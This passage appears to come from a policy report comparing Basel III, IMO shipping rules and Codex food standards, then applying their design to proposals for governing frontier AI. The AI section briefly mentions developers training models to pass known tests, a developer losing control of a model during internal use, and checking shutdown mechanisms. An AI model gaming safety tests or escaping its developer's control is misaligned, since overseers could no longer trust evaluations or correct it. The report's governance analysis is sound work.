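Most European companies have no credit rating, and the standardized approach gives an unrated company a weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use 65% when they calculate the floor, provided their own models put the company's chance of default within a year at no more than 0.5%. Suppose 50 billion of the standardized 100 billion in the example above comes from such companies. At a weight of 65% instead of 100%, that part shrinks to 32.5 billion and the total to 82.5 billion. The floor is then

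0.725 × 82.5 = 59.8 billion,

which is just below the bank's modelled figure of 60 billion. The full floor would cost this bank nothing.

The exception has some justification, because a 100% weight is crude for a sound company that never needed a rating. The Basel text itself allows 65% for such companies in countries that do not use ratings. But the EU's version relies on the bank's own estimate of default risk, and the floor exists because supervisors did not fully trust those estimates.

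### How one delay led to the next

EU law allows the European Commission to adjust the trading-book rules, or postpone them by up to two years, if other major countries apply them differently or late. In July 2024, when the American proposal had stalled, the Commission postponed the rules from January 2025 to January 2026, and in June 2025 it postponed them again, to January 2027. Both times it said it wanted a level playing field for European banks that trade internationally. The two delays used up the time allowed, so in November 2025 the Commission consulted on changing the content of the rules instead, through temporary relief that could last three more years.

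Britain's supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, postponed the reforms three times. In September 2023 it moved the starting date from January to July 2025, the date the American agencies had proposed. A year later it moved the date to January 2026, and in January 2025 to January 2027. It cited uncertainty about American timing, competitiveness and growth as reasons for the last delay. Its final rules, issued in January 2026, keep the 2027 date but delay the new requirements for trading models by a year. The regulator had earlier estimated that the package would raise major British banks' Tier 1 requirements by less than 1%.

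Canada started early, in 2023, and its floor had reached 67.5% by 2024. In July 2024 its supervisor froze the floor for a year to see what other countries would do. In February 2025 it extended the freeze indefinitely and promised at least two years' notice before any further increase. For the bank in the example, a floor of 67.5% requires 60% of the extra capital that the full floor would.

In May 2025 the governors and heads of supervision, including the Americans, unanimously reaffirmed that they expected members to apply Basel III in full and as soon as possible. The Commission announced its second postponement a month later.

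In these announcements, the EU, Britain and Canada link their decisions to Washington's. The announcements are weaker evidence that competition forced those decisions. A regulator under pressure from its own banks and finance ministry has an interest in blaming foreigners, and both the EU and Britain had made growth a priority by 2025.

Some members went ahead while others delayed. China applied its version from January 2024, with simpler rules for small banks, and Japan's international banks followed in March. Switzerland brought in the whole package, including the trading-book rules, in January 2025, although UBS competes directly with the big American investment banks. Switzerland had arranged the emergency sale of Credit Suisse less than two years earlier, which must have made a delay harder to defend. China's banks had less to fear from foreign rivals because they do most of their business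 at home, but that is hardly true of UBS or the largest Japanese banks.

| | Main rules start | Full 72.5% floor | Trading-book rules start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basel timetable** | January 2023 | January 2028 | January 2023 |
| **Canada** | 2023 | Frozen at 67.5% | Fiscal year 2024 |
| **Japan (international banks)** | March 2024 | March 2029 | March 2024 |
| **Switzerland** | January 2025 | January 2028 | January 2025 |
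| **EU** | January 2025 | January 2030, with exceptions to 2032 | January 2027 |
| **UK** | January 2027 | January 2030 | January 2027; models January 2028 |
| **US** | Proposal only | None proposed | Proposal only |

American politicians complained that US banks were the ones at a disadvantage. At a House hearing in late 2025, the subcommittee chairman, Andy Barr, said that US regulators had for too long forced banks to hold more capital than other countries' standards require, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Both sides' complaints have some basis in the rules. American banks are at a disadvantage because they cannot use internal models for loans, while European banks would be at a disadvantage if they had to apply the full trading rules and their American rivals did not. The European Commission went ahead with the lending rules and postponed only the trading rules, where American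 banks had the advantage, which suggests that its concern about competition was more than a pretext.

### How much of Basel III is left

One reading of these events is that peer pressure failed once the largest member defected, and the timetable supports it. New York, London and the euro area, three of the world's main financial centres, will not have the complete package in force four years after it was due. The Committee's promise to publish critical reviews did not stop any of the postponements. Governor Lisa Cook, who voted to publish the American proposals, told the meeting that US participation in international standard-setting ensures a level playing field for American banks. By then, foreign regulators had been citing the lack of a level playing field for almost two years.

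The other reading is that the core of Basel III holds and the disputes are over small amounts. No member has gone back to the low capital requirements or loose definitions of 2007. By January 2025 a majority of the Committee's jurisdictions, including Australia, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong, had the new credit-risk rules and some form of output floor in force, counting the EU's members separately. The full package was never meant to raise overall capital much. The Committee estimated that it would raise large international banks' minimum Tier 1 capital by an average of about 3%, based on balance sheets from the end of 2022, and by little more than 1%, based on those from six months later.

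The second reading is right about the level of capital. A 4.8% cut in the American requirement would lower a required ratio of 11%, for example, to about 10.5%. The loss of safety is real but far too small to undo the reforms made since the crisis.

An average is a poor measure of the output floor's effect, because the floor was aimed at the banks with the most optimistic models and would hardly affect most others. The Committee wanted investors to be able to compare a 12% capital ratio in Frankfurt with one in Toronto or New York, and the departures make that harder. The German bank may be using the 65% risk weight for unrated companies, the Canadian bank has a lower floor, and the American bank would have no floor and no credit models. Their ratios will be more comparable than they were in the Committee's 2013 study, but less comparable than the members agreed in 2017.

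The word "defected" also does not quite fit the United States. It was late, and its 2023 proposal was stricter than the Basel standards required. Other members began delaying while that proposal was still formally pending, so they were at first reacting to uncertainty rather than to weak American rules. If the Federal Reserve adopts its new rules in December, that will end the uncertainty, which has been the most common reason for waiting. Regulators in Brussels and Ottawa would then have to decide whether to finish their own reforms or, as Barr fears, copy the American exceptions.

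## What the standards achieved

The best-measured effect of any of these rules is on oil spills from tankers. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) covers every year since 1970. Our World in Data's *Track oil spills from tankers since the 1970s* describes ITOPF as a non-profit that represents most of the world's tanker owners. ITOPF also sends staff to spills to advise on the cleanup.

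| Period | Spills of 7 tonnes or more per year | Spills above 700 tonnes per year | Oil spilled per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1970s** | 78.8 | 24.5 | 320,000 |
| **1980s** | 45.4 | 9.4 | 118,000 |
| **1990s** | 35.8 | 7.7 | 113,000 |
| **2000s** | 18.1 | 3.2 | 20,000 |
| **2010s** | 6.3 | 1.8 | 16,000 |
| **2020–25** | 7.2 | 2.3 | 7,000 |

In 2025 there were six spills, which released about 4,000 tonnes of oil. The tonnage varies greatly from year to year because a few accidents account for most of it. The Sanchi, lost off Shanghai in 2018, accounts for about 70% of the oil spilled in the 2010s. Without it, that decade's average would be about 5,000 tonnes a year, slightly below this decade's average so far. The number of spills is a better guide to the trend, and it has fallen by more than 90% since the 1970s while the sea trade in oil has grown.

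The improvement has stopped, though. Tankers had six large spills in 2024, the most in any year since 1997, and three more in 2025. These numbers are too small to establish a trend. The ageing shadow fleet is an obvious possible cause, but ITOPF does not release the names of the ships in its database, so outsiders cannot easily check.

### What double hulls contributed

MARPOL can account for little of the first big drop in large oil spills. Spills above 700 tonnes fell from 32 in 1979 to 4 in 1982, before the convention took effect in October 1983. Shipyards were already building some tankers to the new standards, but three years is too short to replace much of a fleet. The oil trade also shrank in the recession of the early 1980s, so tankers were carrying less oil.

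The evidence for double hulls is better. In accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008, a double hull reduced the average size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges, after adjustment for other factors. If a rock pierces the outer hull and the inner one holds, the oil stays in the tank. PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors the oil industry in the part of Alaska where the Exxon Valdez ran aground, notes in a review that a double hull does not prevent the accident itself.

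A double hull can reduce the number of spills, because some accidents then release no oil. *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills* (Homan and Steiner, 2008) found that double hulls and the higher liability in the American Oil Pollution Act both significantly reduced the number of spills in the United States. The liability rules were purely American, so their effect was not an achievement of the IMO. *Modelling the impact of double hull technology on oil spill numbers* (Glen, 2010) used ITOPF's worldwide counts up to 2005 to estimate how many spills there would have been without double hulls. Other changes in regulation had no significant effect in its models. However, it is hard to separate causes using yearly totals, because double hulls and satellite navigation spread through the fleet in the same years.

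Oil spills in American waters were already at historically low levels between 1991 and 1995, when few tankers had double hulls. *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (National Academies, 1998) found that collisions and groundings, the accidents in which a second hull helps most, caused only a small part of the oil spilled from tankers in those years. It attributed the low levels to several other changes, including greater awareness among owners and operators. Double hulls therefore probably explain little of this early decline, but a good part of the later one.

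### Two rules for the same oil

MARPOL also dealt with the oil that tankers released on purpose. After a delivery, about 0.4% of the cargo still clung to the tanks, or 400 tons on a ship carrying 100,000 tons, and crews pumped it out with the washing and ballast water. Governments adopted two kinds of rule against this. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) describes what each required.

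One kind limited discharges. Within 50 miles of land, a ship could release only water that left no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile, and over a whole ballast voyage no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For the ship above, the total limit is

100,000 ÷ 15,000 = 6.7 tons,

so a captain who obeyed would keep more than 98% of the residue on board.

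The other kind of rule required equipment. Depending on its age, a large tanker needed separate ballast tanks, a system for washing its cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water, or both. Separate ballast tanks cost about $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Handling residue carefully to meet the discharge limits could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. Owners therefore had a financial reason to obey the discharge limits and evade the equipment rule.

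Many crews ignored the discharge limits, but by the early 1990s well over 90% of large tankers had the required equipment. Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to how each rule was enforced.

A breach of the 60-litre limit was hard to prove, and only the flag state could prosecute it. Breaches of the total limit were easier to detect, because a tanker that arrived at a loading port with completely clean tanks must have dumped its residue. But the inspectors who could check for this worked in oil-exporting countries, which had little reason to spend money protecting other countries' beaches. The recovered oil was also worth most to the cargo's owner, which was often not the company that ran the ship.

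Equipment is visible during construction and in any port. An owner who wanted to leave it out needed the cooperation of a shipyard, a classification society and an insurer, none of which gained much from helping. Without the proper certificate the ship could hardly trade, and a port state could detain it. Checking cost governments little because surveyors were already inspecting the ship. The rule also helped prevent illegal discharges, because even a careless crew had much less oily water to get rid of when the ship had separate ballast tanks.

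This comparison provides stronger evidence than most studies of treaties. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that an agreement may succeed because it is well designed or because its problem was easy, and that easy problems also attract different designs from hard ones. Here both rules addressed the same problem, so their design is the most plausible explanation for their different results. The lesson applies only where engineers can build compliance into the equipment.

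Illegal dumping of other oil has continued. In the OECD report *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*, Crist (2003) identified sludge from heavy engine fuel as the largest source. Ships are supposed to burn it in an approved incinerator or pay a port to take it. In Crist's examples, a ship that dumped its waste saved about $50,000 to $400,000 a year, and fines were often too low to outweigh the savings. He estimated that 10–15% of the world fleet persistently broke the environmental rules.

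Nobody has a reliable count of how much oil ships now dump. Seas At Risk's *The State of Shipping and Oceans* (2023) attributes 90% of all oil discharged by ships to deliberate dumping, but Seas At Risk is a campaign group. The National Academies' *Oil in the Sea IV* (2022) reports that accidental spills from tankers and barges in North American waters fell from 5,300 tonnes a year in the 1990s to 200 in the 2010s. It puts routine discharges from commercial ships at less than 10 tonnes a year, but that estimate assumes every ship obeys the law, so it leaves out illegal dumping.

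### Ships and lives lost

Ship losses have fallen about as steeply as oil spills. The insurer Allianz counted 27 total losses of ships above 100 gross tons in 2024, down from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. An earlier Allianz study put the annual loss rate at one ship in 100 in 1912 and one in 670 in 2009. With a world fleet of more than 100,000 ships, the 2024 rate was roughly one in 4,000.

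Work at sea has also become safer, though global data are poor. Roberts (2008) found that fatal accidents on British merchant ships fell from more than 350 per 100,000 seafarers a year just after the First World War to about 11 by the early 2000s, which was still many times the rate for British workers in general.

SOLAS is only one of many possible causes. Radar, satellite positioning and weather forecasts have also improved greatly, and ships are better built. But some of the new technology reached the whole fleet because SOLAS required it. Automatic identification systems, which broadcast a ship's position to others nearby, became compulsory in stages from 2002, and electronic charts from 2012. A study that attributes all of the improvement to technology will therefore understate the effect of the rules.

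Few studies isolate the effect of a single SOLAS rule. Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009) compared accidents on Greek ships before and after the ISM Code and found fewer caused by human error afterwards. They did not compare these ships with similar ones without the Code, so anything else that changed around 1998 could explain the result. The evidence for port inspections is better, because inspectors board some ships and not others. Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij use this difference to estimate how much an inspection reduces the risk of total loss.

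Ferries allow a rough comparison, since SOLAS covers international voyages and leaves domestic ones to national law. On domestic routes, the Doña Paz collided with a tanker in the Philippines in 1987, killing more than 4,000 people, and the Senegalese ferry Le Joola capsized in 2002 with far more passengers than it was built to carry, killing more than 1,800. On international routes, the Estonia sank between Tallinn and Stockholm in 1994, killing 852 people, and the al-Salam Boccaccio 98 sank between Saudi Arabia and Egypt in 2006, killing about 1,000. The two international accidents killed fewer people, but four accidents cannot show how much SOLAS contributed. Poverty, old ships and weak policing of overcrowding also matter.

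### More capital in banks

The average CET1 ratio of large international banks, measured by Basel III's definitions, rose from about 7% in mid-2011 to more than 13% by the mid-2020s. Regulators were not the only cause, because investors and trading partners also wanted banks to have more capital after 2008.

A European case shows that capital requirements do have an effect of their own. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told a group of banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9%. It chose the largest banks in each country, so a mid-sized bank in a small country could be included while a similar bank in Germany was not. Gropp, Mosk, Ongena and Wix (2019) compared the selected banks with similar banks that were left out. The selected banks raised their ratios considerably more, but mainly by lending less and hardly at all by raising new capital. This supports the Basel Committee's preference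 for long phase-ins.

In December 2022 the Basel Committee published an evaluation of its post-crisis reforms. It found that banks had become more resilient, according to both their capital and liquidity ratios and measures based on market prices, and it found no considerable harm to lending or to banks' cost of capital. This is consistent with the European study, which examined a sudden demand during a debt crisis, whereas the Committee looked at a decade of gradual change. However, the Committee was judging its own work, and because the rules covered nearly every large bank, it had few others to compare them with. During the pandemic, the main shock of that decade, governments also protected banks from losses by supporting borrowers on a huge scale.

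### Does capital prevent crises?

*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter, Schularick and Taylor, 2021) uses bank balance sheets from 17 advanced economies going back to 1870. Banks funded around 30% of their assets with capital in 1870, but less than 10% after the Second World War. Countries whose banks had more capital did not have fewer crises, as would be expected if capital prevented them. Rapid credit growth and heavy lending relative to deposits were much better warning signs than low capital.

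Economies whose banks entered a crisis with more capital recovered faster, presumably because those banks could absorb losses and keep lending.

The finding on prevention may be flawed. Creditors may insist that banks taking greater risks hold more capital, in which case capital could reduce the chance of a crisis without this showing in the data. Even so, the study makes it hard to defend Basel III as a way to prevent crises. The stronger argument for it is that it makes crises shorter and less damaging.

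### The failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had a CET1 ratio of about 12% when it failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. At the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. The bank did not deduct those losses when calculating its capital.

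Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies whose managers knew one another. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next day, together about 85% of the bank's deposits.

American exemptions from the Basel standards contributed to the failure. In 2019 regulators had exempted banks of this size from the full liquidity coverage ratio, Basel's 30-day liquidity requirement. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve calculated that the bank would have been about 9% short of the full requirement in December 2022. Closing that gap would have helped, but it could not have covered a run this fast. Even under the full Basel rules, the bank's largest losses would not have counted in its capital ratio, because banks do not have to deduct losses on bonds they intend to hold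 to maturity. Basel leaves interest rate risk mostly to the judgment of supervisors, who had noticed the bank's problems but acted slowly.

Credit Suisse is a more awkward case for the Basel Committee because Switzerland applied the standards and added its own. The bank reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022 and liquidity well above the minimum. Its clients had stopped trusting it after years of scandals and losses, and withdrew 138 billion francs of deposits in three months. On 19 March 2023 the government arranged its sale to UBS, with public guarantees.

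The group's ratio also looked better than the position of its parent company, which owned the foreign subsidiaries. The Swiss supervisor had let the parent value them generously, which a parliamentary inquiry later criticized. The proposal to make UBS back its foreign subsidiaries fully with capital is a response to the same weakness.

Neither failure led to a crisis like that of 2008. Other banks' capital probably helped, but so did the Federal Reserve's emergency loans and the American decision to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank. Nobody can tell how the banks would have done on their capital alone.

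### Lending outside the rules

Strict rules for banks can also push lending towards firms that the rules do not cover. Investment funds, insurers, finance companies and other non-banks now hold about half of the world's financial assets. Many of these institutions are old and useful, and pension saving would have made the sector grow even without Basel III.

Studies of particular loan markets are more informative than the total. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018) found that non-bank lenders nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015. They attributed about 60% of the growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30% to better technology. Irani, Iyer, Meisenzahl and Peydró (2021) studied large company loans and found that banks short of capital kept fewer of them, while non-banks bought more. In the 2008 crisis, loans funded by non-banks were sold more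 heavily and their prices were more volatile.

Moving a loan from a bank to a pension fund that cannot suffer a run may make the financial system safer, but moving it to a fund that borrows from banks may leave much of the risk with the banks. Higher bank capital ratios therefore overstate the improvement in the whole system, by an amount no one has measured well.

### Why Codex has almost no results to report

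Researchers can measure how closely national limits match those of Codex, as Li and Beghin's index does, and how limits affect trade. Ferro, Otsuki and Wilson (2015) found that stricter pesticide limits made countries less likely to export a product to a market, but had no clear effect on how much they sold once they had entered it. Such research is useful to exporters, but it doesn't measure effects on health.

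Illness is much harder to link to a Codex text. WHO estimated that unsafe food made 600 million people ill in 2010 and killed 420,000. Most of these illnesses came from microbes, and in most cases no doctor identified the food responsible. Countries also adopt Codex texts at different times and in different forms, often while improving their laboratories, water supply and refrigeration, so a fall in illness could come from any of these changes.

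The health effects of residue limits are also hard to measure. Because of JECFA's safety factors, people who slightly exceed an acceptable intake will rarely become ill, so a limit could work as intended without any visible change in health statistics. A country that measured residues in food before and after adopting a limit could at least show whether farmers had changed their practice.

The closest thing to causal evidence is Minor and Parrett's (2017) estimate that requiring American juice producers to use HACCP, a hazard-control method for food businesses, prevented about 500 illnesses a year. This supports the method, which Codex recommends, but it is weak evidence for the effect of Codex itself, because American companies developed HACCP and the United States would probably have required it without Codex.

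### The evidence compared

| Outcome | Size of change | Strength of causal evidence | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tanker spills of 7 tonnes or more** | From 79 a year in the 1970s to 7 in 2020–25 | Moderate for the decline since the 1990s, weak before | Better navigation; American liability law |
| **Oil lost per tanker accident** | 62% less with a double hull | Fairly strong | Double-hull ships are newer |
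| **Tankers fitted with required equipment** | Well over 90%, while many crews ignored discharge limits | Strong | Washing with crude oil also saved cargo |
| **Ships lost** | From over 200 a year in the early 1990s to 27 in 2024 | Moderate for port inspections, weak for the ISM Code | Better ships and navigation |
| **Bank capital** | CET1 ratio from about 7% to over 13% | Strong that requirements raise ratios | Pressure from investors after 2008 |
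| **Frequency of banking crises** | No clear link to capital | Weak | Riskier banks may hold more capital |
| **Recovery after a banking crisis** | Faster where banks had more capital | Moderate | Stronger economies may have stronger banks |
| **Illness from food** | Unknown for Codex standards | Almost none | Clean water, refrigeration and national food laws |

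## How these design features would fit frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023, researchers and company heads have proposed several bodies to set safety rules for these models, and most of the proposals borrow from existing institutions.

### The proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the plan closest to the IMO. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies. National regulators would license developers, large training runs and big data centres. The organization would check that each country's rules met the standard and that its regulator could enforce them. Member countries would refuse goods made using AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling that country advanced chips. To be certified, a country might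 have to write these trade limits into its own law, which would make enforcement the default.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four separate bodies. A commission would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and a governance organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would widen access to advanced AI, and a fourth would run joint safety research. Only the governance organization would do work like that of Codex, the IMO or the Basel Committee.

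Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They have technical staff and can also speak for a government. Fort rates three possible groups of countries:

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten like-minded countries, including the US, and the EU** | High | Low | High |
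| **The US and China, perhaps with the others** | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Worldwide** | Low | High | Low |

These ratings are judgments. A worldwide body can avoid the low score for expertise, since Codex has nearly worldwide membership and gets its scientific advice from separate expert committees.

In May 2026 OpenAI supported creating a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks and share information about risks.

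In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body based on FINRA, the private organization that polices US stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Under the plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, industry would provide most of the money. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that OpenAI's called it "thoughtful".

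The body Hassabis proposes would be national, so it would have less in common with the IMO than with the American tanker laws that pushed the IMO to act. He hopes it will lead to shared international standards.

### What exists now

Several governments' AI institutes, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, belong to a network that works on joint testing but cannot make binding rules.

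On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive results, and shared warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The text contains no common limit on acceptable risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

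Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, meant to give all countries the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue open to every country. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, 2025).

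American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI risks directly, including in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks produced no common safety rules.

### How frontier AI differs from food, ships and banks

Codex standards apply to food from millions of farms, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that frontier AI rules could focus on five to ten companies. A regulator could know each of these companies, but one large developer outside the rules would leave a serious gap.

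The technology also changes much faster. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train. If the trend continues, then after three years the same performance will need only

10²⁴ ÷ 10^(3/2) ≈ 3 × 10²²

operations, about one-thirtieth as many. A rule that took three years to come into force would miss models as capable as the ones it was written for. It would also catch many models that were no longer near the frontier, since developers keep increasing the computing they use. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figures, 20 times the suggested threshold.

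Tests of AI models are immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that changing the wording of a prompt can greatly change a result, and that nobody can foresee every dangerous ability. It quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. AI testers have no equivalent of the ractopamine dose that JECFA found had no measurable effect on six volunteers' hearts.

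Beef with drug residues harms people only when they eat it, but an AI model can cause harm before its developer releases it, for example if a thief copies it or the developer loses control of it during internal use. A test before release would come too late for these risks.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for frontier AI than for food, shipping or banking. Publishing a report on how a model helped to design a pathogen could help an enemy, which is not true of publishing a residue limit. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that a body with early access to every developer's models would become a prime target for spies. Governments may also suspect foreign inspectors of stealing their companies' methods.

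Finally, customers use a model over the internet, so it does not pass through a port. If the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can copy it. The chips and data centres behind it are easier to find. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each kind of controlled nuclear equipment.

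The older bodies also learned much from disasters. Governments wrote the first SOLAS after the Titanic sank and Basel III after the financial crisis. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this is a poor way to learn about AI, because the harm could be greater and the time to respond shorter.

### Expert assessment and proof of safety

Under Codex, experts assess a risk and governments decide what to do about it. This division would suit AI better than food in one respect, because an assessor with access to an AI model could run its own tests, whereas JECFA depends on studies that drug companies have paid for. Hassabis wants the standards body to build up tests that developers have not seen, so that they cannot train their models to pass them.

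Access is the difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues say companies now grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They propose putting funding and access in the same multi-year contract so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

JECFA publishes the reasoning behind its assessments, and independent assessment of frontier AI would lose some of its value if the assessors could not do the same. Nguyen and colleagues propose a public rating, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for governments. That is probably the best available compromise, but a country without access to the classified details would have to take the rating on trust.

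Goal-based standards, like the IMO's for hulls, should go out of date more slowly than detailed rules. Under such a standard, a developer might have to show that its model gives an amateur no significant help in making a biological weapon, but could choose how to achieve that. Belfield suggests requiring a structured safety argument before a large training run, as regulators do for nuclear power plants.

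Proof of safety is much weaker for an AI model than for a ship. Engineers can calculate how thick a hull plate must be for a given sea, but nobody can make a similar calculation for an AI model. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that failing a test of dangerous ability probably means a model is safe in that respect, but passing does not necessarily mean it is dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be unable to guide an amateur through laboratory work. Regulators could therefore use cheap tests to clear weak models and reserve expensive trials for the rest, provided the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the models' abilities.

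Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a single score, which soon goes out of date. The ISM Code shows the danger of this approach, since shipping companies often kept good paperwork while operating poorly. Requirements for things an inspector can see, such as a tanker's separate ballast tanks, would be harder to evade. For AI, an inspector can check who has access to a model's weights and whether the shutdown mechanism works, though the mechanism is useful only if someone notices the problem in time.

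### Minimums and tacit acceptance

AI standards should be floors, as Basel's are. The risks are poorly understood, so a country that wants more testing should not have to prove the need for it. WTO law can make Codex standards act as ceilings, and an exporting country might try to use an AI standard in the same way. The founding agreement should state plainly that countries may set stricter rules.

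Perhaps few countries would use their freedom to set rules stricter than the international minimum. Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, just as banks do when a supervisor wants to exceed the Basel minimum. If few countries did go further, the minimum would have to be strict enough to provide most of the protection.

Tacit acceptance, which treats countries that don't object as having consented, would suit lists of required tests and computing thresholds. It works only within a treaty that countries have already joined. The IMO's waiting periods are also far too long for AI. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every three months, while a SOLAS amendment takes at least 18 months after adoption to enter into force. An AI treaty could allow a few weeks for objections to a new test and a year for objections to changes in the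 main obligations.

Governments would also have to decide how to count objections. The IMO counts both countries and tonnage. If an AI treaty counted computing power in place of tonnage, the United States could probably block a change alone. If it counted only countries, governments with no frontier developers could outvote those that have them. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. No voting rule would stop a powerful country from threatening governments that support a measure it opposes, as the United States did with supporters of the IMO's Net-Zero Framework.

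### Market access and peer review

The United States spread double hulls by closing its ports to new tankers without them. A large country could similarly bar companies from offering untested models to its residents. Frontier developers need large markets to recover their huge training costs, so they would take the threat seriously.

Trager and colleagues propose a sanction that goes further and would be hard to apply. It covers goods made using uncertified AI, but a customs officer cannot tell which model an engineer used to design a car. A country also cannot block a published model that people have already downloaded, and a developer can do harm without selling anything.

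Refusing to sell chips is a better substitute for closing a port, because chips are physical and few companies can make them. Its political weakness is that the United States and its allies control much of the supply, so the sanction would work against other countries but hardly against the United States. Belfield adds that the approach depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power.

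Published peer reviews avoid some of these problems. Reviewers can compare national rules without seeing any models, so countries would risk few secrets. Bank supervisors corrected most of the deviations that Basel's reviewers found in their capital rules, and AI regulators might do the same, though legislatures probably would not.

Unlike Basel's reviews, the reviews for frontier AI would have to cover practice as well as legal texts. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, examined public information on 24 countries. Most had the necessary institutions but were weaker at testing models and verifying compliance, and fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A review of laws alone could miss such weaknesses. The reviews would also have to be completed within months, whereas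 Basel's reviews of its 2017 reforms will run until 2030.

### Seats for companies and countries

Limiting the role of AI companies in standard-setting would be harder than limiting that of food companies, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand the technology. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues think a public majority is not enough, and compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for favourable credit ratings before 2008. They would fund the writing of standards only from neutral sources, but let companies pay for shared testing equipment.

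A limit on industry seats is easy to write and worth having, but it may achieve little alone. Banks have no seats on the Basel Committee, yet they influence its rules through the data they supply. A legal right to test models would better protect an AI body from industry influence, because the body would depend less on what developers chose to tell it.

A small founding membership suits a technology with few producers. Trager and colleagues and Ho and colleagues see a case for starting with a few countries. Downs and colleagues suggest letting others join later, which worked for the Basel Committee partly because foreign banks needed access to New York and London.

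China has its own leading developers and a large home market, so it could refuse a standard written without it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews historical work arguing that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A US-led AI body could face the same suspicion even if it offered China a seat. If China joined as an equal founder, the first standards would probably be weaker but would cover far more of the frontier.

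### One rule through three procedures

Suppose an AI body already exists and uses the procedures of Codex, the IMO or the Basel Committee. In January 2027, a government proposes a rule that before releasing a frontier model, a developer must test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and must send the results to its national regulator.

Under the Codex procedure, two rounds of drafting and comment would take until about early 2030 if nobody objected, or until early 2034 at the pace of the allergen labelling guidelines. One country could not outvote the rest, but a determined group could delay the draft for years, as opponents did with the limits for bovine somatotropin. The finished rule would be voluntary, and WTO law would not help enforce it against countries with laxer rules.

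The IMO procedure could produce a binding rule by about September 2029 if governments moved as fast as they did on ship security after the attacks of 2001. Slightly more than a third of the votes could defeat the rule at adoption. After adoption, it would fail if objections came from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's computing power, if computing power replaced shipping tonnage as the measure. The developer's home country would be the first to enforce the rule, as a flag state is for its ships. Other countries could keep an untested model off their markets, but could not detain it as they can a ship in port. All this assumes that the treaty is already in force, and the IMO's founding convention took ten years to enter into force.

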